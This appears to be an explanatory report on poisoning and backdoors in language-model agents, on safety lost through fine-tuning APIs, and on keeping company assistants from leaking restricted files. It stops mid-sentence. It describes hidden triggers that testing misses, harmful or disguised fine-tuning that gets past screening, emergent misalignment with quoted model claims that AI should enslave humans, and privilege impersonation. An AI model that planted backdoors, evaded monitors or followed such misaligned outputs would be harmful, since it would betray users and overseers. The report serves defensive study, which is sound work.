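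The tests missed the backdoor because none of the questions contained the trigger and the poisoned text was too small a part of the training data to affect the model's other abilities, so more questions of the same kind would not have helped.

The agents occasionally wrote the harmful command without the trigger, in up to 0.06 per cent of tries in one set of tests. Behaviour this rare would not show up in a capability score, but a tester who recorded and checked every command over a very long trial might notice it.

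### Checking where the data came from

For datasets that are lists of web addresses, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Anyone downloading the dataset can then discard files that have changed since its maker recorded them. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this. The check also discards many harmless files, because the change can be as minor as a website resizing a picture. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A matching hash also doesn't show that the original file was harmless.

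For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested delaying each snapshot so that volunteers have time to undo bad edits. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits undone from 50 to 90 per cent, leaving a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot.

A general web crawl has no trusted original to compare it against and no editors. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from a page's main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and treat new comments as riskier. Websites could also require accounts or moderate comments. A developer that removed all comments would prevent influence through them, but would also lose useful discussions.

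### Filtering and private training

Ordinary quality filters remove most comments, whether or not they are poisoned. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments. Zhang and colleagues point out that a false claim in plain English has none of the faults these filters screen for. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

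Hu and colleagues argue that a filter for poisoned documents would have to be nearly perfect, because so few may be enough for an attack. This is a fair concern for attacks that make a model produce gibberish, where 250 documents were enough. But even an imperfect filter makes an attack harder. If it removed 99 per cent of poisoned documents, an outsider would have to plant a hundred times as many to get the same number through.

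NIST notes that differential privacy can also limit poisoning, which follows from its definition. But the protection weakens quickly as an attacker controls more records. Under VaultGemma's guarantee, 250 poisoned sequences would have a combined ε of up to 500, which offers no protection.

### Examining the finished model

Developers can also look for a backdoor after training. NIST describes methods that try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably changes a model's answers, and others that look for differences between clean and poisoned models. Developers who find a backdoor can retrain the model or remove the parts responsible.

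Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers whose backdoors have a fixed trigger. A tester can search for a trigger for each answer on a classifier's short list, but a language model can write almost anything, so the tester may not know what behaviour to look for. One of the more general methods learns to recognise poisoned models from thousands of example models, and training that many large language models would be far too expensive. NIST also cites research showing that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack.

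Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs. Developers would know the triggers, so they could measure whether the backdoors survived later training and whether detection methods found them. This would provide evidence about models far larger than academic researchers can afford to train.

Developers can't be sure their data is clean, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. This can stop a harmful command even if no one has found the trigger or the documents that planted it.

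## Access to fine-tuning, 2023 to 2026

A customer who pays for fine-tuning chooses the entire fine-tuning dataset, while an outside author's text makes up at most a tiny share of a model's training data. The customer therefore has far more influence over the fine-tuned model than an outside author could have over the original. Fine-tuning produces a private copy of the model, so a bad dataset affects only the people who use that copy.

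### What a fine-tuning API lets a customer do

To get reports in the house style, the surveyors would collect a few dozen past requests, pair each with the report a colleague wrote in reply, and upload the file. The provider uses its own servers to train a copy of its model on these pairs, then gives the firm a private model name to send queries to. The firm never has the weights. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, recommends starting with 50, and gives the training time as several minutes or hours.

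Each example consists of a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and the desired answer *a*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe the training as a search for the change Δθ in the weights θ that minimises

Σᵢ −log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ).

The program adjusts the weights to make the desired answers as probable as possible. The training objective covers only the customer's examples and does not reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so the model will keep refusing them only if the new training happens not to change that behaviour.

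Fine-tuning gives a customer more influence over a model than query access does. A prompt leaves the model's safety training in place, but fine-tuning can change how the model responds even to inputs that look nothing like the training examples. Qi and colleagues point out that companies designed their safety training for people who could only send prompts to a fixed model. In NIST's terms, a customer who can fine-tune has training data control as well as query access, and through the data has some indirect control of the model.

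### What customers use it for

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. According to OpenAI's guide *Model optimization*, fine-tuning lets customers teach a model from more examples than would fit in a single prompt, and then send shorter prompts, which cost less and get faster answers. Customers can also train on sensitive material without including it in every request, or train a small, cheap model to do one job as well as a large one. The guide suggests fine-tuning for tasks such as classifying text, nuanced translation and producing output in a fixed format.

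OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that a programming assistant from the company Cosine, built on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, solved 43.8 per cent of the problems in a test of real software repairs, the best score at the time. The announcement does not give a score for the same assistant running on ordinary GPT-4o, so it is hard to tell how much the fine-tuning contributed.

### Safety training lost to a few examples

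Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Meta's Llama 2 on their own machines. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of requests that received a 5, the most harmful grade.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 (7B), before | Llama 2 (7B), after |
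|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's guide requires at least ten examples, so the minimum does not prevent this kind of training.

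The lower half of the table is more worrying for an ordinary customer. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary questions and answers, and the researchers used versions without any safety-related questions. Nobody would train on them to remove a safeguard, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose more than fivefold. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may partly erase the model's safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less cautious. They also found that requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

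Both models are now several generations old, so the exact percentages say little about current products.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The harmful examples in that study resembled the behaviour they produced. In February 2025 another group reported a stranger result, which they called emergent misalignment. The later journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

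The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to programming, including a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with her husband have him killed. Across eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When GPT-4.1, a newer model, was fine-tuned in the same way, the rate was about 50 per cent, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

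Comparison models trained on secure code did not show similar misbehaviour, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flaws alone therefore cannot be the cause, and Betley and colleagues think the misbehaviour comes from the intention the examples imply. A model that learns to secretly insert flaws into a stranger's program may be learning to act like someone who wants to harm people.

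They also compared these models with ones fine-tuned to stop refusing, as in Qi and colleagues' work. The comparison models complied with harmful requests but did not show the broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, but volunteered dangerous advice to people who had not asked for it. A provider that tested only for refusals could therefore pass a badly misaligned model.

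Other researchers have repeated the finding. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the same code and questions on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Chinese models, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and alignment scores fell in all four. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips has also caused broad misbehaviour, at rates of up to 40 per cent. Betley and colleagues checked an open-weight model every ten training steps and found the narrow skill and the broad misbehaviour too intertwined for stopping early to work as a remedy. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less harm elsewhere.

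The surveyors probably need not worry much about this if their old reports contain only occasional mistakes. Betley and colleagues cite work in which at least 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and in which a little further training on good examples reduced it. Most of the datasets were at least partly artificial. The percentages come from answers to a handful of questions, judged by GPT-4o, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not predict practical harm. Still, the finding surprised even specialists, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can predict the effect of a dataset by reading it.

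### Safety scores that change from run to run

In June 2025, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council studied how reliably such damage can be measured. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, they fine-tuned two small open-weight models on Alpaca and Dolly, with 14,624 examples from each. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. Then they sent the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each one fulfilled.

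Fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant in every case, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, two copies of the same model, fine-tuned with the same data and settings, fulfilled 73 and 82 per cent of the requests. Even a single fine-tuned model scored differently when the researchers repeated the test. A difference of a few points between two models, or between models with and without a new safeguard, may therefore be due to chance. Most studies in this area train each model only once because of the cost.

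Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This did much less damage than training on the original answers, so the harm seems to come mainly from what is new in the data rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

It is not certain which versions of the models the team started from. The paper describes both models as already trained to follow instructions, but the names it gives, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, belong to the versions without that training. If the team used those versions, the models had less safety training to lose, and the results are stronger evidence of unstable measurements than of lost safeguards.

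### The limits of screening examples

A provider's obvious defence is to check the data before training on it. OpenAI did this in 2023, but its checks did not stop any of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. The researchers separately tried OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening can catch openly harmful data. Screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which the surveyors' clients might not like.

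Better screening does not help if the data contains nothing to flag. Qi and colleagues wrote another set of ten examples without any toxic content. Every screening tool they tried, including GPT-4, passed it, and training on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 0 to 87.3 per cent. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that any defence that judges examples or queries one at a time has this weakness, because each can be harmless by itself.

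A customer may not know there is a problem, for example when distilling one model into another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed every number with an unpleasant association, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a person checking the dataset would have found only numbers.

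### Testing the trained model

A provider can also test the fine-tuned model. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's log showed that the company tested each new model against its usage policies before letting them query it. One test took 13 minutes. On its Azure service, Microsoft rejects datasets with too much harmful content, without charging for the failed job, and also tests the finished model before a customer can deploy it.

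Such measures appear to help. On average, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after training on Alpaca or Dolly than before, whereas the open models fulfilled more. Fraser and colleagues could not find out why, because they could not see what OpenAI did during or after training. The few harmful replies that remained were sometimes more offensive than anything from the original model.

A test before release can find only behaviour that its questions bring out. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this with a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave replies rated most harmful to 4.2 per cent of ordinary test requests, not far above the original model's 1.8 per cent. When the requests contained the trigger, the figure rose to 63.3 per cent. Betley and colleagues also trained models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present.

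The provider can monitor a fine-tuned model after release because the model still runs on the provider's servers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) formally defines this task. The provider turns a model *M* and a customer's dataset *D* into a new model *M*_D, then must catch as many harmful uses of *M*_D as possible while keeping the service useful to honest customers. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B for ordinary purposes and for seven attacks that disguise harmful exchanges. They then compared four ways of detecting harmful requests. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the datasets in each group.

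| Method | Ordinary fine-tuned models | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9–99.8% | 0–0.2% |
| A separate, trusted model reads the text | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% |
| The fine-tuned model judges its own input | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% |
| A probe reads the fine-tuned model's activations | 99.6–100% | 96.8–100% |

The probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations from one layer of the model and estimates whether the request is harmful. It probably works because a customer can disguise the text, but the model still has to make sense of the request to answer it, and this affects the activations. Only someone with white-box access can run a probe, so the provider's control of the weights gives it an advantage over the customer. The probe takes very little extra computation.

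The results are strong but come from a fairly narrow test. The researchers trained the probe on four of the seven kinds of attack. On the other three, it scored 96.8, 99.3 and 99.5 per cent, so the paper's headline figure of over 99 per cent is slightly generous. A probe trained only on undisguised text did much worse. No one tried to adapt an attack to the probe, and Nasr and colleagues' work on prompt injection gives reason for caution about defences tested only against fixed attacks. The researchers also did not train the probe on the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues describe.

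Another option is to add examples of refusals to the customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. With Alpaca, adding 500 refusals reduced it from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better. Even the reduced rates were well above the original model's.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027.

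The notice gives no reason. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that its newer models were much better at following instructions and formats. The company also said that prompting had become cheaper and faster and that fewer customers needed fine-tuning. The forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* opens with a post by a developer who wondered whether OpenAI was trying to save money and thought the decision weakened the main appeal of its services.

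Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the date for removing fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. A customer can't move its model elsewhere because it never had the weights. It can train a different model on the same examples, but it would have to test the new one from the beginning.

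The closure also affects research. Qi et al., Betley et al. and Fraser et al. all studied OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning API. After January, outsiders will need an arrangement with the company to repeat such experiments on its newer models. Charnock et al. propose a similar arrangement for evaluators, in which the middle level of access includes fine-tuning.

### What other providers offer

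Other companies still sell fine-tuning. In May 2026 Sawers reported that business customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* describes a procedure much like OpenAI's, in which the customer uploads a file of examples and chooses a training method.

Training services also exist for open-weight models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used one called Tinker to fine-tune Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters and is far too large for an ordinary office computer. It used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional numbers. A company that runs such a service can screen its customers' data and test the resulting models, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, but a customer it turns away can download the same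 weights and train them on rented hardware.

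## Company assistants and the permissions on the files they read, 2023 to 2026

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own files also has to decide which employees may use the model. File permissions do not carry over into the weights, so anyone who can query the model may learn something from any file it was trained on. An assistant that only searches files can also reveal restricted ones, even when nobody is trying to get at them. A trainee at the surveyors' firm can ask an ordinary question and get an answer based on a file that the server would not have let her open.

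### Searching under the wrong account

The surveyors' IT team has to give the assistant's search software an account on the file server. The easiest choice is a service account (one that belongs to a program instead of a person) with permission to open every file. The software can then index the whole server, and nobody will complain that the assistant missed a file. But the server then checks the service account's permissions instead of the trainee's, so the assistant's answer to her can include salary rows.

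Permission-aware retrieval prevents a company assistant from disclosing the contents of files to employees who may not open them. When the software indexes a file, it stores each passage with the file's access control list, which names the people and groups who may open the file. When an employee asks a question, the software looks for passages with a similar meaning and gives the model only those from files the employee may open, so the model can't disclose the others. The permission check compares a name with a list, so rewording the question doesn't change the result.

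The software has to keep its copies of the lists up to date. If a partner closes a file to trainees on Monday and the index refreshes on Friday, the assistant will use the old list for four days.

### Files that too many people may open

Suppose that in 2019 somebody at the firm shared a folder of disciplinary letters with all staff by mistake. Nobody noticed, because nobody had a reason to browse that part of the server. Now a trainee asks the assistant how the firm deals with lateness, and it summarises a colleague's final warning. The software correctly found that she had permission to read the letter, but she had it only because of the 2019 mistake. Security staff call this oversharing.

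*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, cites a 2024 news report that customers had found the company's Copilot assistant could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Loose permissions would be enough to cause this. The paper also says that business groups still see data leaks and weak security controls as significant barriers to adopting such tools.

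The assistant gives nobody new permissions, but it removes the effort of searching that had kept badly shared files out of sight. To fix this, somebody has to do the tedious work of reviewing who can open which files, preferably before the firm switches the assistant on. Software can flag a folder that looks too widely shared, but the folder's owner may have to confirm whether the sharing was intentional.

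### A model trained on everybody's files

Retrieval checks can't protect files that the firm has used for fine-tuning, because the model can answer from its weights without retrieving anything. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on data including its pay policies, then lets an employee outside HR use it. The employee might learn the policies by asking about them, or by accident while drafting something else.

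The model might also paraphrase a policy, or write a letter that assumes it. Removing names and account numbers from the training files would not help either, because a pay policy or a plan to buy a competitor is sensitive even without personal details.

In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) measured how much a model can retain from restricted groups of files. They used public film reviews and recipes as stand-ins for company documents, and treated each film or type of dish as a separate access level. They planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each group's training text, then fine-tuned a small model on all the groups together. For the typical film, the model rated only about one in 270 million phrases of the same length as more probable than the planted one. For the typical dish, the figure was about one in 23,000. They repeated the phrase deliberately, but a department's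 files also repeat project names and prices many times.

### Permitted facts and a restricted conclusion

Suppose the partners have secretly decided to close the firm's Leeds office, and only they can open the memo recording the decision. But every surveyor can open a staff rota with no Leeds bookings after June, a letter asking the Leeds landlord about ending the lease, and a quotation from a removal company. A trainee asks the assistant whether she could work from Leeds in the summer. The assistant finds all three documents and replies that the office appears to be closing.

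If *F*(*u*) is the set of files that user *u* may open and *R* is the set of files retrieved, permission-aware retrieval guarantees that

*R* ⊆ *F*(*u*).

The memo is not in *F*(*u*), and the assistant never retrieves it. But the assistant's answer is a new text computed from *R*, and it makes the same main point as the memo. The software checks permissions one file at a time, so it has the aggregation problem that military security models left unsolved.

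It is debatable whether this counts as a leak, because the assistant told the trainee only what she could have concluded from three documents she was allowed to read. But the partners were relying on nobody putting the documents together. If they foresaw the problem, they could restrict access to one of the three. They could also instruct the assistant never to discuss the closure, but they would have to write the secret into its instructions, and it might leak from there.

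Filtering the answers cannot guarantee protection either. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that people can combine permitted outputs to produce a forbidden one.

### Permission for everyone involved

An assistant often writes for someone other than the person asking. For example, a surveyor might ask it to draft a reply to a client. She is allowed to open the firm's internal estimate of its profit on the job, so a check on her permissions lets the estimate into the model's input. The draft may then mention the estimate, which the client is not allowed to see.

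Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose checking the permissions of everyone who takes part. A company may give someone a fine-tuned model only if that person may open every document used to fine-tune it. When the assistant retrieves files, every participant must be allowed to read them, including anyone copied in on an email and anyone who can read a shared document that the assistant is editing. If the client isn't allowed to see the profit estimate, an assistant that sends email on its own must leave it out. An assistant that only prepares drafts may ask the surveyor for explicit consent to use it.

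They justify this strict rule by arguing that the alternatives only lower the probability of a leak. Data loss prevention tools, which many companies already use, scan outgoing text for patterns such as payment details or health records, but can't determine whether an answer to an employee came from training files that she may not open. Differential privacy gives little protection to a secret that appears throughout a department's documents. Detectors sometimes miss injected instructions. Checking a list of participants against a list of permitted readers, as the rule requires, has no such error rate.

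Most offices would accept a safeguard that leaked once in a million answers, but the measured leak rates for simple safeguards are far higher. When Sun and colleagues put the permission rules in the system prompt and relied on the model to follow them, one small model disclosed restricted information in 9.0 per cent of its answers and another in 42.2 per cent. The best models of late 2026 probably follow such rules more reliably, but a company would have to measure that for its own files and rules.

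Bhatt and colleagues say that their design "provably protects confidentiality". They argue that if everyone who receives an answer was entitled to read all its sources, nobody can learn the contents of a forbidden source from it. This argument covers the service account, the model trained on mixed files and the email to the client. It doesn't cover the disciplinary letters, because the rule depends on the access lists being correct, and the paper leaves detecting wrong lists to other work. It also doesn't cover the Leeds office, because the trainee was entitled to read every source.

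### What the rule leaves to train on

The rule severely restricts the use of fine-tuned models. The surveyors' house-style model was trained on old reports, and a new client is not entitled to read other clients' reports, so the firm could not use that model to write anything for the new client and would have to go back to a general-purpose one. The house-style model would still be useful for internal notes.

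A company that wants all its staff to use a model can train it only on documents that all staff may open, while a model trained on every document may have almost no permitted users. To choose the users and the training documents, Bhatt and colleagues represent permissions as a network that links each person to every document they may open. They look for a biclique, which is a group of people and a group of documents in which every person is linked to every document.

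Suppose the surveyors' firm has 30 staff and 10,000 documents. All staff may open 2,000 of these, the 12 surveyors and three partners may open another 5,000, and only the partners may open the remaining 3,000.

| Who would use the model | People | Documents all of them may open | People × documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 30 | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Surveyors and partners | 15 | 7,000 | 105,000 |
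| Partners | 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The method picks the option with the largest product, so the surveyors and partners would get a model and the other 15 people would not. An administrator can also name the group and let the software find the documents. No known method can always find the largest biclique quickly in a big company. As a shortcut, the researchers start from each distinct access list, collect every document that all the people on it may open, and then add anyone else who may open all of those documents. This should work well in companies where a few access lists govern most documents. Microsoft offers a version of the method in Copilot Tuning, a service for training models on a company's own data.

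Multiplying people by documents gives a lunch menu the same value as a structural survey. The paper suggests giving important documents or people more weight as a possible improvement. It reports no measurements of the resulting models' quality, so how much quality a real company would lose is unknown.

Permissions also change after training. If a partner revokes a surveyor's access to one of the 7,000 documents, the surveyor should also lose access to the model, unless the firm trains a new one without that document. With a search index, the firm would only need to update one access list.

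### A separate model for each group

A company can train a separate model for each permission group instead of choosing a single group. To save storage, it can use low-rank adaptation to give each group a small add-on, called an adapter, to one shared model. A trainee then never uses a component trained on the partners' files.

The drawback is that each component learns from less text. Segal and colleagues compared the perplexity of this approach with that of one model trained on everything. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When each group had its own model, perplexity on new text from the group's own files rose from 15.6 to 27.9 for the recipes and from 41.6 to 54.2 for the film reviews.

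Such fixed divisions also leave more to maintain, and Sun and colleagues point out that they become unwieldy as the number of roles and permission levels grows. For example, a surveyor who also handles complaints and sits on the pay committee needs either three components or a fourth trained on the combination.

### Two models that have to agree

DOMBA, a method by Segal and colleagues, is meant to learn from everybody's files without disclosing them. It splits the groups in half and trains one model on each half's files. Both models then calculate probabilities for every next token, and the software favours tokens that have a high probability in both models.

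Suppose an answer has reached the words "The firm will close its office in". A model trained on the partners' files gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.9, and one trained without them gives it 0.01. Averaging the two would give 0.455, which would probably reveal the secret. DOMBA instead rescales the two sets of probabilities to make them comparable, takes the smaller value for each word, which keeps "Leeds" unlikely, and then adjusts the results so that they add up to one. The models mostly agree on ordinary grammar and common phrases, so taking the smaller value there does little harm to the output.

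Each group should still benefit from its own files. For the partners, the software uses a version of the second model further trained on their files. Both models can then predict "Leeds", and the answer to a partner can include it.

The table compares the three approaches. The last two columns give scores for an attempt to tell a restricted word from a similar unrestricted one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

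| Method | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, reviews | Secret test, recipes | Secret test, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A model for each group | 27.9 | 54.2 | No restricted text in training | No restricted text in training |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA predicted permitted text almost as well as the unrestricted model and greatly reduced the leakage, but did not quite eliminate it. The researchers also proved a limit on how much the combined model can raise the probability of a token that is likely under only one of the two models. In their tests, the combined model raised a token's relative probability to at most 4.69 times its level in the less informed model. With an ordinary average, the maximum was about 13 billion times.

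The company has to run two models for every answer, which costs more. The greater difficulty is that no secret can appear in both halves. If HR and finance both hold salary figures, their files must go in the same half, along with those of any other group that shares a secret with either. Segal and colleagues expect that most organisations could divide their files this way, but they have not tested it. A small firm may be unable to. The surveyors' client names probably appear in surveys, invoices, complaints and the partners' email, so nearly all the firm's files would have to go in the same half.

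The experiments used a model with 117 million parameters, chosen because it was trained before many of the films came out, so its training data could not have covered them. The experiments did not test users who belong to several groups. The proof holds for a model of any size, but the small loss in quality might depend on size.

### Steering a model by permission

Two methods from 2026, developed by overlapping teams in China, adjust the model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights. Both rely on the observation that activations in the middle layers shift in a consistent way when the system prompt states a different permission level. Sun and colleagues found that in one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of this variation, so a small trained adjustment can target it.

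They tested their method, PERMIT, on questions about medical records that contained fields the user was not allowed to read. "Quality" is a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and accurately the answers gave the permitted facts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, leaked | Llama 3.1 8B, quality | Qwen2.5 7B, leaked | Qwen2.5 7B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Permission rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
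| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| PERMIT, the better version | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

PERMIT added at most 0.3 seconds to answers that took a little over two seconds. When users pretended to have higher privileges, Llama leaked in 1.0 per cent of cases with PERMIT and in 14.0 per cent with rules in the prompt.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs no training. The software averages the activations from sample questions for each department and uses each average as a reference point. If a new question's activations are close to the reference point for the user's department, the model answers normally. If they are very far from it, the software refuses. If they are in between, the software pushes them towards that point.

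The paper reports up to 86.5 per cent fewer permission violations, but the absolute reduction was small because violations were already rare. Restricted terms appeared at rates of 2.5 to 4.7 per cent without any control and 0.5 to 0.9 per cent with it. The results for users who impersonated someone in another role are more informative. About 90 per cent of these attempts succeeded with no rules, about 29 per cent with rules in the prompt, and about 9 per cent with steering. Answers took 10 to 25 per cent longer. The questions were synthetic, and another language model graded most aspects of the answers.

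The objection to both methods is that only the model's behaviour keeps restricted text out of its answers. The text is usually already in the model's input or weights when it refuses a request, whereas a file server that refuses a request leaves the file where it is. At a leak rate of 2.5 per cent, one answer in 40 discloses restricted material, and a persistent trainee could ask 40 questions in an afternoon. An auditor can also use an access list to check who could open a file last March, but has no equivalent record of what a steered model would have disclosed.

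Sun and colleagues accept much of this. They don't claim a formal guarantee, and they present PERMIT as an addition to existing access controls. It could be useful when a document mixes permitted and restricted material. A billing clerk may need the dates in a medical record but not the diagnosis, and a permission on the whole file can't separate them. If the record has fixed fields, though, ordinary software could remove the diagnosis before the model receives it.

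Steering also does not solve the Leeds problem. Zhang and colleagues say their method is likely to fail when information from different departments is combined. They tested only single questions, so their results don't show whether it works against a user who collects a little information from each of twenty answers.

### Secrets in the weights or in a library

Armed forces and intelligence agencies, which have more at stake than a surveying firm, already use commercial models for secret work. In May 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US military had agreed to use seven technology companies' AI on its classified systems (*US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, 2026).

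Those models could read secret documents but had not trained on them. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to change this. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models in accredited data centres, and material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would become part of the weights. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with the right clearance. The Pentagon intended to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. It is not clear whether the plan has gone ahead.

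Training models on secret intelligence could make their answers more accurate and detailed. The main worry is that staff could obtain information above their clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out this risk if the whole department used one model. Public disclosure is less of a concern because the models would stay inside the military. The problem is the same as in the HR example, but with secret intelligence instead of pay policies.

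Intelligence agencies also divide secrets by subject, so a high clearance alone does not entitle anyone to see everything. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, on what would happen if every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret sources about Chinese weapons, but could ask the assistant for the sources' names.

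The alternative is to keep the secrets in a searchable library outside the model. The Iraq analyst's assistant searches only the documents she is cleared for, passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on a secure server, and can delete the exchange afterwards. If she asks about China, the assistant finds nothing, because the library holds no Chinese documents and the model never trained on any. German reports that 14,000 government teams subscribe to Ask Sage, which sells such systems. Raymond runs another company in this market, so both he and Ask Sage benefit from the argument against training models on secrets, but the argument is sound and matches what the Microsoft researchers concluded about ordinary offices.

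A library also makes it easier to change models. In 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon began moving its classified work away from Anthropic's models. In September, a senior official said the move was about 90 per cent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the Pentagon had trained its secrets into one company's model, it would have had to repeat that training with each new supplier and account for every copy of the old weights.

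The drawback is that a model looking up a few passages for each question does not acquire an agency's vocabulary or its experience of similar cases. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much." She added that with too little, it can't do its job.

### Labelling each answer

An agency still has to decide who may read what the assistant writes. A simple rule is to give each answer the highest label of anything that went into it. For inputs *d*₁ to *d*ₖ,

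label(answer) = max(label(*d*₁), …, label(*d*ₖ)).

Labelling an answer secret whenever the model has read a secret file follows the Bell-LaPadula rule against copying secret material into an unclassified file. It is safe for that purpose because the software doesn't need to work out which parts of the answer came from which document. The answer carries the secret label even if the model mixed, paraphrased or disguised a secret passage. Where files have lists of readers instead of levels, the equivalent rule is that only people allowed to read every input may read the answer.

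The person who asked can always read the result, provided that the assistant retrieved only documents she was cleared for. The trouble starts when she wants to send it to somebody. Suppose 5 per cent of the passages in her library are secret and the assistant retrieves 20 for each question. If it picked them at random, the chance that at least one was secret would be

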